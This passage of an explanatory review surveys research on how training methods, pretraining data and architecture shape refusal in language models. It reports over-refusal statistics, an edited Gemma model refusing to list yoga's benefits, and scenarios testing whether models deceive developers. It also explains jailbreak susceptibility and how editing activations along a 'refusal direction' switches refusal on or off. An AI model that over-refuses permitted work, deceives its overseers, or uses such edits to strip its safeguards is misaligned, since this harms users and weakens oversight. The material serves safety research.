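ORPO had the lowest rate of harmful answers on both sets for every model, though its lead over Ra-SFT on StrongREJECT was negligible for Qwen. It also refused fewer safe prompts than SFT. Ra-SFT was hardly better than SFT on WildJailbreak, but it refused far fewer safe prompts. According to a summary in the paper's appendix, Ra-SFT had the largest safety gain, but that doesn't fit these figures.

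Averaged over the three models, the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 42% after SFT, 40% after Ra-SFT and 15% after ORPO. Averaged over the three methods, it was 38% for Llama, 29% for Gemma and 30% for Qwen, so the method made more difference than the model. Their effects on over-refusal were closer to equal, with averages ranging from 23% to 53% across methods and from 23% to 46% across models.

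### What changed inside the models

The researchers also estimated a refusal direction for each version from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, every method moved the direction away from the starting model's, and the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, whereas after Ra-SFT it built up gradually through the layers.

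Other patterns depended on the model. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The researchers estimated how much each part affected refusal by swapping activations between harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects with every training method. In Llama, the most influential part after SFT was a single attention head that worked against refusal. After Ra-SFT it was an MLP that promoted refusal, and after ORPO the influence was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, many parts had similar effects after SFT and ORPO, while the effects after Ra-SFT were more uneven and came mainly from MLPs.

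These differences between models may have causes other than architecture. All three are transformers, but they differ in pretraining data as well as in the number and size of their layers. Gemma was also trained partly to imitate a larger model, and the researchers suggest this may be why it behaves differently.

### How closely the data matched

The paper describes its comparison as holding the training data fixed, but the ORPO runs used 11,179 prompts and the others used 20,000. ORPO needs a rejected answer for each prompt, so the researchers built pairs by matching the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts with the original dataset. They mention no Alpaca prompts in the result. If there were none, the ORPO training set was all safety data, while the SFT set was one-fifth safety data. Over three passes, the ORPO runs would have used about 33,500 safety examples, compared with 12,000 for SFT.

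This difference could account for a good part of ORPO's lower rate of harmful answers. It explains the over-refusal results less well, since a model trained entirely on safety data would likely refuse more safe prompts, but ORPO's models refused fewer than SFT's.

ORPO also seems to have reduced the models' general ability somewhat. On 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions, where guessing would score about 25%, Llama scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT. Gemma scored 45% after ORPO and about 53% after SFT. A less capable model may produce fewer answers that a judge counts as harmful, even if it has not learned to refuse.

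Part of the mismatch is unavoidable because ORPO learns from unsafe answers that SFT never uses, and Ra-SFT learns from GPT-4o's explanations, which contain GPT-4o's judgments about harm. A difference between the methods may therefore come from the loss or from the extra text it requires. Qwen complicates the comparison further because it may have had some post-training already. It refused 17.2% of safe prompts at the start, and the paper calls it a reasoning model with a thinking mode.

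The published margins of error show how much the results depend on the choice of test prompts, but not how much they would change if the researchers trained the same model again. Even without retraining, two test runs of the same Gemma checkpoint after ORPO gave different refusal results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods, including SFT, DPO and ORPO, on chat models that already refused harmful requests. The models were trained on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, then tested to see how far refusal had weakened. After 25,000 tokens of training, the results of five models grouped mainly by model, but by 400,000 tokens they had begun to group by method. Short training runs could therefore understate how much the method matters.

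However, the average differences were small. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all amounts of training on mathematics, the rate of harmful answers was 6.8% with ORPO and 8.5% with SFT. On the other three datasets, every method averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. The data differed here too, because the preference methods also trained on unsafe answers marked as rejected.

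Together, the two studies make it likely that the training method affects refusal separately from the choice of prompts. They don't reliably show how big the effect is, and the large advantage for ORPO in the table is probably an overestimate.

### Training a model to reason about a policy

Ra-SFT teaches a model to explain its decision, but the explanations don't have to follow any written rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that uses such rules directly. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI makes the fine-tuning examples:

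1. Take a prompt from a known safety category, such as privacy, and add the written policy for that category, with an instruction to consult it.
2. Have a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer. The reasoning will usually refer to the policy.
3. Use another model, which can also read the policy, to discard examples with unsafe answers.
4. Remove the policy from the prompt, and train on the original prompt followed by the saved reasoning and answer.

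Because the prompt no longer contains the policy, the model has to learn to reproduce the relevant parts from its weights. Unlike ordinary refusal examples, which show only the decision, these examples also show which rule applies and why. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge model scoring answers against the policy. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, compares this stage to training on human feedback, with an AI in place of the human raters.

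OpenAI first used deliberative alignment on its o-series models, whose weights are private. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI also used the method to teach these two open-weight models to refuse a wide range of content, resist attempts to get around their refusals, and prioritize instructions by source, with system instructions placed above a user's.

Others have adapted the approach without OpenAI's training data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes training weaker models on reasoning and answers from stronger ones. The larger teacher models generally gave safer responses on the training prompts.

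### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

With refusal training, OpenAI rewarded a model according to whether it correctly refused or complied. This works poorly for dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues developed for GPT-5, rewards the content of the answer instead. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for answer $i$ is

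$$r_i=h_i\cdot s_i$$

where $h_i$ is a helpfulness score and $s_i$ a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes safe alternatives and clear explanations of a refusal, as well as direct answers.

Suppose a dual-use question could get one of three answers. A detailed answer is very helpful but mostly unsafe, with $h=1$ and $s=0.1$, so it earns 0.1. A bare refusal is safe but of little use, with $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and also earns 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might have $h=0.6$ and $s=1$, which earns 0.6, so training would favour it.

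To test the approach, the researchers trained two models with a setup similar to o4-mini's. One received refusal training and the other safe-completion training, but the architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data were the same. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded every answer as safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

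The safe-completion model was safer than the other model on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point higher on malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

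Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Human judgment | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 |
| Share of comparisons in which the answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The reviewers also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers as clearly unsafe. Their ratings matter because, unlike the automatic graders, the reviewers didn't rely on OpenAI's own definition of safety.

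However, the automatic grader rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably less severe.

The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly a result of how answers are scored. The grader gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to an answer that offers safety education, and 3 to one that offers suitable alternatives. A model that learns to add advice to its refusals will score higher whether or not a malicious user finds the advice useful. The human preferences are better evidence of usefulness because the reviewers compared answers directly instead of using that scale.

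This experiment is better controlled than the three-method comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because safe-completion training also changed the fine-tuning examples and the policy on illicit behaviour. The new examples taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. Under the revised policy, the response depends on whether an answer would meaningfully help someone do harm.

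It also shows that comparisons of refusal rates can be misleading when developers use different training methods. A model trained to give limited answers to dual-use questions may refuse less often than one trained on refusals and still be at least as safe.

### Refusal within model families

If refusal came mainly from post-training, models from the same developer might behave alike even when they differ in size and design. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, looked for this pattern in 21 open-weight models. They collected more than 7.1 million answers to prompts from four benchmarks, and two judge models labelled each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

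A model's over-refusal rate told them almost nothing about its rate of harmful compliance (the correlation was −0.03). They found that behaviour was more stable within model families than between them, and concluded that post-training objectives shape safety behaviour more than architecture does. On ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic groups, Llama models refused harmless prompts more often than Qwen models:

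| Model | Refusals of harmless ToxiGen prompts |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.3% |

The Qwen models are very consistent, unlike the Llama models. Hasan and Biswas tested the difference with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. It gave $F=5.73$ and $p=0.07$ for over-refusal, and $F=3.42$ and $p=0.14$ for harmful compliance. Neither p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

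The six rates in the table reproduce the first $F$ value. They also give a variance of about 31 for the Llama models and 0.12 for the Qwen models. The paper reports only the Qwen variance when it describes over-refusal as stable within families.

Results from larger models weaken the claim further. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench that resemble unsafe ones. Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.3%, about the same as Qwen 2.5 72B.

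The measurements of harmful compliance are also less certain than those of over-refusal. The two judges' rates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. One judge found unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 8B ten times as often as the other (1.12% against 0.11%).

Even if refusal behavior were perfectly stable within a model family, that wouldn't show that post-training was responsible, because successive models from one developer tend to share architectural choices and pretraining data as well as post-training methods. Comparing families gives some evidence against architecture as the cause. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are both transformers of similar size and design, but their over-refusal rates on OR-Bench were 11.1% and 0.8%. Pretraining could still explain the difference.

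The same data allow a better comparison, between Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B. DeepSeek made its model by training Qwen 2.5 32B further on answers from its larger R1 model, so the two share an architecture and a pretraining run. On OR-Bench's 655 harmful prompts, the DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers 15.7% of the time, while the Qwen model gave none. Both refused fewer than 0.2% of the harmless prompts. Post-training can evidently make a large difference when the architecture stays the same, but one pair of models can't show whether it generally matters more than architecture.

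### Changing the architecture

Transformers use attention to combine information from different tokens, while recurrent and state-space models update an internal state as they process each token. Hybrids use both. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found that models of all these types represent refusal in a similar way. For example, a classifier trained to recognize harmful prompts from a transformer's activations also worked on a state-space model after the researchers rotated one set of activations to line up with the other.

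This representation therefore does not require attention. The models could still refuse at different rates, because a model may represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

Measuring the effect of architecture on refusal rates requires models that differ in little else. The closest available pair is Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the attention in three quarters of Olmo 3's layers with a recurrent mechanism and kept the rest of the recipe as similar as possible. The hybrid reached the same score as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. As a proof of concept, the paper also applied the Olmo 3 post-training recipe to the hybrid.

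The hybrid differs from Olmo 3 in more than architecture, with 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion and midtraining that used a more heavily filtered dataset and larger batches. Still, comparing the two models' refusals would be much more informative about architecture than comparing Llama's with Qwen's.

A controlled test could train base models of these two architectures on the same text, in the same order and with the same tokenizer. Separate copies of each base model would then be safety-tuned with two different methods, such as SFT and ORPO, to give four combinations. The prompts, preferred answers and number of passes through the data would be the same for all four. Comparing them would show the effects of the architecture and the tuning method, and whether the better method depends on the architecture. Each combination would need several runs with different random seeds.

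Even this design couldn't hold all the data fixed if it included reinforcement learning, because each model would then train on answers it generates itself. Researchers could use the same prompts and scoring function, but the answers would differ from the first step. Pretraining is the most expensive part of the test, and few groups could afford to repeat it. Varying only the safety tuning on one published base model costs far less, which helps explain why there is more evidence about training methods than about architecture.

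## What pretraining contributes to refusal

The same safety tuning can produce different refusals in different base models. To measure this, researchers need base models that differ in a known way, so they have to repeat at least part of pretraining. So far they have done this with small models. Most in this section have 1 to 2 billion parameters and the largest have 6.9 billion, while many open-weight chat models have tens or hundreds of billions.

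### One safety recipe on 75 base models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same post-training to 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each. The base models come from Ai2's DataDecide project, which ran pretraining on each of 25 data recipes three times, with a different seed each time. A data recipe is a pretraining corpus together with how it was filtered, deduplicated and mixed. A seed is a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training text.

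Chang and colleagues post-trained each base model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They used SFT on the Tülu 3 data, including its safety examples, and then DPO. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. These prompts wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. The researchers used WildGuard to judge the answers and estimated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

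### How often a model fails to refuse

The researchers first averaged each model's non-refusal rate over all the prompts and looked at why the averages differed between models:

| Source of the differences | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run, within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The data recipe has the largest estimated share, but the intervals overlap too much to show whether the recipe matters more than the run. All three sources probably matter, including the order of the post-training examples, which developers rarely think of as a safety decision.

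The averages for the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and a single model typically differed from its recipe's average by about as much (3.4 points). As a result, testing one model from each of two recipes ranked the recipes wrongly 23% of the time. Testing three base models per recipe would cut the typical error to 2.0 points.

Developers normally release only one pretraining run of a model. If larger models vary as much as these do, a gap of two or three points between two companies' models could come from chance in pretraining.

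WildGuard also missed many refusals on these prompts. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, but an audit of those labels lowered the estimate to 28%. The variance shares in the table are corrected for such errors.

### Which prompts a model fails on

Two models can fail to refuse equally often but on different prompts. To measure how similar the models' patterns of failure were, Chang and colleagues correlated their non-refusal rates across prompts. Correlation ignores differences in the overall failure rate. If one model fails on three prompts at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and another at 40%, 50% and 60%, their correlation is 1, although the second model fails much more often.

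With only 20 answers per prompt, sampling noise would lower the correlation even between two identical models. The researchers removed this effect with a standard correction:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the measured correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities, each estimated by comparing one half of that model's answers with the other half. For example, a measured correlation of 0.78 between two models with reliabilities of 0.96 becomes 0.81.

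The corrected correlations depended mostly on whether the two models came from the same pretraining run:

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run (and therefore recipe) | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Moving to a different run of the same recipe lowers the correlation by 0.173, from 0.984 to 0.811. Changing the recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032, to 0.779. The first drop is about 5.4 times as large as the second, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 7.2.

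This ratio applies only to which prompts a model fails on. The pretraining recipe may account for about half of the variation in how often models fail, so pretraining data may still matter for safety. The 25 recipes differ in source, filtering and deduplication, and adding a lot of safety text to a corpus might change the pattern more than these differences do.

The result otherwise held up well. Sharing a run raised the correlation in all 25 recipes, in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and when the researchers replaced Tülu 3's safety examples with other public data. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Without the noise correction, their labels gave a difference of 0.156 between models that shared a run and models that shared only a recipe. WildGuard's labels gave 0.203 on the same answers.

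Still, a correlation of 0.779 between models that share neither run nor recipe is high. Some prompts are hard for every model and others are easy. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts on which one model failed most often and tested other models on them. A model from another run of the same recipe failed on these prompts only about 7% less often.

The differences between runs are much clearer for specific pairs of request and jailbreak. In one part of the test set, 1,212 prompts combined 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of each request and each template, the advantage of sharing a run grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on another model from the same run 67% of the time, but on a model from a different run of the same recipe only 27% of the time. A safety test on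 one checkpoint therefore only partly predicts how the model would behave if the developer trained it again.

These differences are distinctive enough to identify which run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, then tried to match the other model from each run to it using only the non-refusal rates. They matched all 75 correctly. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still found the right run 98% of the time. The same method identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases. The two models from each run differed in post-training only in the order of examples, so the study doesn't show that the method would work after different fine-tuning.

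### Repeating a run from the same seed

Models from the same run might behave alike simply because they have the same starting weights and data order. To check, Chang and colleagues repeated one of Ai2's pretraining runs twice with the original data, code and seed. Their starting weights matched Ai2's bit for bit.

The runs still diverged, because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. With three significant digits, for instance, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

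In a short test, the weights of three runs from the same seed differed by a few parts per million after the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. After a full run of 69,369 steps, the weights of a rerun with the same seed were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

The refusals also diverged. After post-training, models from the original run and the two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the figure was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run. Repeating the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between those two figures. On harmless prompts, the reruns agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds did.

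The researchers also did one training run that shared only the starting weights with an earlier run, and another that shared only the data order. Neither shared factor made the models' refusals measurably more alike.

So even if a developer published its data, code and seed, anyone who repeated the training would probably get a model that refuses a somewhat different set of prompts. Only the weights preserve the exact behaviour. This evidence comes from two reruns of one small model, and the researchers did not force the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, which might have made the runs more repeatable. Few developers would be willing to check this at scale, because one rerun of a 1B model took about 745 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s and larger models need far more.

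### The last text before post-training

Another way to compare base models is to branch them from one partly trained model, which costs much less than repeating the whole run. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B after about 49 billion tokens and trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each. The copies differed only in this final window of text:

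- ordinary web text
- web text chosen with a different filter
- writing about values and how AI systems should behave
- safety text, containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

All six branches then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen for helpfulness. After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the safety branch 88.2%. These two branches also differed by only about a point in general ability and in following instructions.

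DPO weakened refusal in both, but by different amounts. The table shows the fall in the refusal rate on three sets of harmful prompts, in percentage points:

| Test set | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The web branch ended at a refusal rate of about 57%, compared with 64% for the safety branch. A developer who tested the two models after SFT would have had no reason to expect this.

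The same thing happened with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Both branches learned equally well to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. The training rewarded only correct answers, so the drop in refusal was a side effect.

Mathematical text and the differently filtered web text gave no protection, and the writing about values gave almost none. Lu and colleagues call the effect of synthetic educational text partial, but after DPO that branch's overall refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's ($p=0.59$). Text other than safety content may therefore also help refusal survive later training.

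To test whether order matters, the researchers trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three test sets, DPO lowered refusal by 20.9 points when the safety text came last and by 35.9 points when it came first. Training on web text afterwards apparently cancelled most of the safety text's benefit.

The effect also shrank when the final window was a smaller part of the model's training. Here "protection" is the web branch's loss of refusal minus the safety branch's:

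| Tokens before the final window | Window as a share of earlier training | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The middle figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds. In a second test, the researchers kept the 49-billion-token starting point and shortened the window instead. A window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none.

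For comparison, Olmo 3's midtraining was about 1.7% as long as its main pretraining run. So real midtraining can be long enough, relative to pretraining, for its content to matter, but no one has shown that the same percentage has the same effect in a larger model with far more training.

The 150-model study is a reason for caution here. Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training with three seeds, but the main comparison used only one copy of each branch, so some of the differences could come from chance during the final window. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because a new safety branch that went through its text only once gave similar results. So did the same experiment on Pythia 1B, where web text led to a loss of 25.3 points and safety text to a loss of 10.5.

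After DPO, the safety branch also refused more harmless requests than the web branch, though not with Pythia. WildGuard's harmfulness ratings differed little between the two branches' answers. In OLMo, then, the safety text seems to have done more to preserve a general tendency to refuse than an ability to pick out harmful requests. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a model was trained on last alongside its test scores.

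### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining data

Unlike refusal training, a pretraining filter removes documents on a dangerous subject before the model can learn from them, so the model has less to reveal if it complies with a harmful request. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses.

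In the full study, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They targeted biology knowledge that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms checked every document. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
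2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, read the remaining documents and removed those it considered too close to the target subject.

One version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. A weaker version used the classifier during midtraining and removed only 5.0% of the documents at that stage. Filtering added less than 1% to training compute.

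The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about the target knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models scored close to chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

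The filtered models also stayed below the unfiltered model's score after further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers. The best post-training safeguards in the comparison lost their effect much sooner, and even training on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened them. This matters for open-weight models because anyone can train them further.

The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it. Given a paper's abstract, they answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered model. The models were small, had no chat training and were tested mainly with multiple-choice questions. The study therefore measured what the models knew and provides no evidence about whether filtering changes a chat model's refusal rate.

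Filtering may also work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using language models to rate web text on a five-level risk scale and filtering the training data by those ratings. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project, the filtered ones did not consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because these come from few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. The explanation is plausible, but they present it as speculation.

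Even when a filter removes facts, a model may infer them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this by training a 135-million-parameter model on an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They kept sentences of the form "drug B leads to heart failure", which a patient might need, and removed sentences that started from the harm and named a drug that causes it. The model could still often infer the reverse connection, and it gave harmful answers in 31% of one set of adversarial tests. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

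In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by adding training steps that make the unwanted text less probable. In a test on medical text, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been through filtering. Filtering may also work better in larger models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), earlier work by Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more as model size increased, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

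*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering training data one of the most durable defences available for open weights, but notes that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filters as hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses.

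Developers also use "filtering" to mean other things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety filter that removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Readers therefore can't conclude that a model lacks dangerous knowledge just because its developer says it filtered the pretraining data for safety.

### Adding safety-related text to pretraining

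Instead of removing text, developers can add text that shows how an assistant should behave. A base model may already learn some refusal from such text in midtraining. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that an Olmo base model could refuse harmful requests selectively before any post-training, depending on the first few tokens of its answer. The model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests with one opening and 42.4% with a very similar one.

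Rosser and Lee found that the midtrained Olmo 3 model did not usually refuse when it continued a tuned model's answer. The two findings are compatible if the base model can refuse but needs post-training to refuse reliably. In that case, their filtering experiment removed the examples that make refusal the normal response.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves as an AI assistant. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of such text and asked them to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios, such as one where the model could deceive a developer. The model trained on the unmodified text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced the rate to 31%. Adding synthetic stories and articles about AI systems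 behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

The researchers based the added documents on the same scenarios as the test questions, so that similarity could explain part of the improvement. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions with no matching documents.

All the models then received the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's recipe. With a system message asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the unsafe action 34% of the time, while the model with the added positive text chose it 9% of the time. This is good evidence that pretraining text can affect behaviour after post-training, but the test did not measure refusal. The team could not afford to repeat pretraining with other seeds. The 25-point gap is much larger than the run-to-run differences in the 150-model study, although that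 study measured something different.

The evidence on when to add such text is mixed. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from adding it in the last 1% of base-model training, which fits with OLMo 2, where the final window was also important. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) instead reports that, with ordinary text generation, models were safest after later harmless fine-tuning if their safety data began about 20% of the way through pretraining. The studies used different text and tests, so they don't yet support a general rule.

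Li and colleagues went further and added safety labels throughout the pretraining text. After each passage of up to about 100 words, a classifier added a short label marking the passage as safe or identifying the kind of harm it involved. The SFT answers had the same labels, so the model learned to check its own writing as it wrote. A 1.7-billion-parameter model recognized 91% of unsafe answers when trained with labels in both stages, compared with 80% when only the SFT data had them. The approach also made models of up to 4 billion parameters more resistant to adversarial prompts.

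Much of the benefit depended on the developer keeping control of the model. In one test, the researchers mixed a few of their own examples into a user's harmless fine-tuning data and kept the model's self-checks on, and the model gave no harmful answers. Without those two measures, as with downloaded weights, the rate of harmful answers was 21%. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the rates were 7% with the measures and 80% without them.

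## What the weights show about how refusal is computed

Most of the experiments so far judged a model by its answers, which are all that a person using a chat interface can see. If a model complies with a harmful request, that person may not be able to tell from the answer whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and complied anyway. Researchers who have the weights can look for the difference inside the model.

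### Recording and changing activations

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to the values in that list. OLMo 2 1B has 16 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token, so a 50-token prompt produces about 1.6 million activations across the layers. Anyone with the weights can record all of them for hundreds of prompts and look for patterns.

A pattern in a model's activations can accompany refusal without causing it. For instance, harmful prompts may mention weapons more often than harmless ones, so activations that represent weapons would differ between the two groups even if they had no effect on whether the model refuses. To test causation, researchers change only one part of the computation and see whether the output changes.

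Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used this method to find where models store facts. They asked a model whether the statement "The city of Seattle is in France" was true. They then replaced its activations at one token and one layer with those recorded from the same statement about Paris. If the swap moved the answer from "false" towards "true", that location carried information about the fact. They repeated this for every token and layer, and found almost the same locations in the base Llama 3.1 8B model as in its tuned versions. Post-training had left these locations largely unchanged, but the result for refusal was different.

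### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}\mathbf{x}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

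Here $H$ is the set of harmful prompts, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $|H|$ and $|B|$ are their sizes. The vector $\mathbf{x}(t)$ lists the activations for prompt $t$ at one layer and one token. The researchers used the tokens that the chat template adds after the user's instruction, at which point the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Two harmful prompts give (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average to (5, 6). Two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). The difference between the averages is $\mathbf{r}=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's score is 0.6 times its first activation plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful average scores $0.6\times5+0.8\times6=7.8$ and the harmless average scores 2.8. A new prompt with activations (5, 5)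 scores 7.0, so on this measure it resembles the harmful ones.

In all 13 models, editing the activations along this direction changed whether the model refused. This causal result is much stronger evidence than a difference between two averages. After one such edit, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

However, it doesn't show what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all of the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones, so the formula can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that they named the "refusal direction" for its effect on the model and that it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

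Later studies compare directions by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Directions that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and perpendicular ones have a cosine of 0. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a cosine of 0.1 or 0.2 can be well above chance.

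### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as questions with missing information or tasks they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy formed one group, and those for incomplete or impossible requests formed another.

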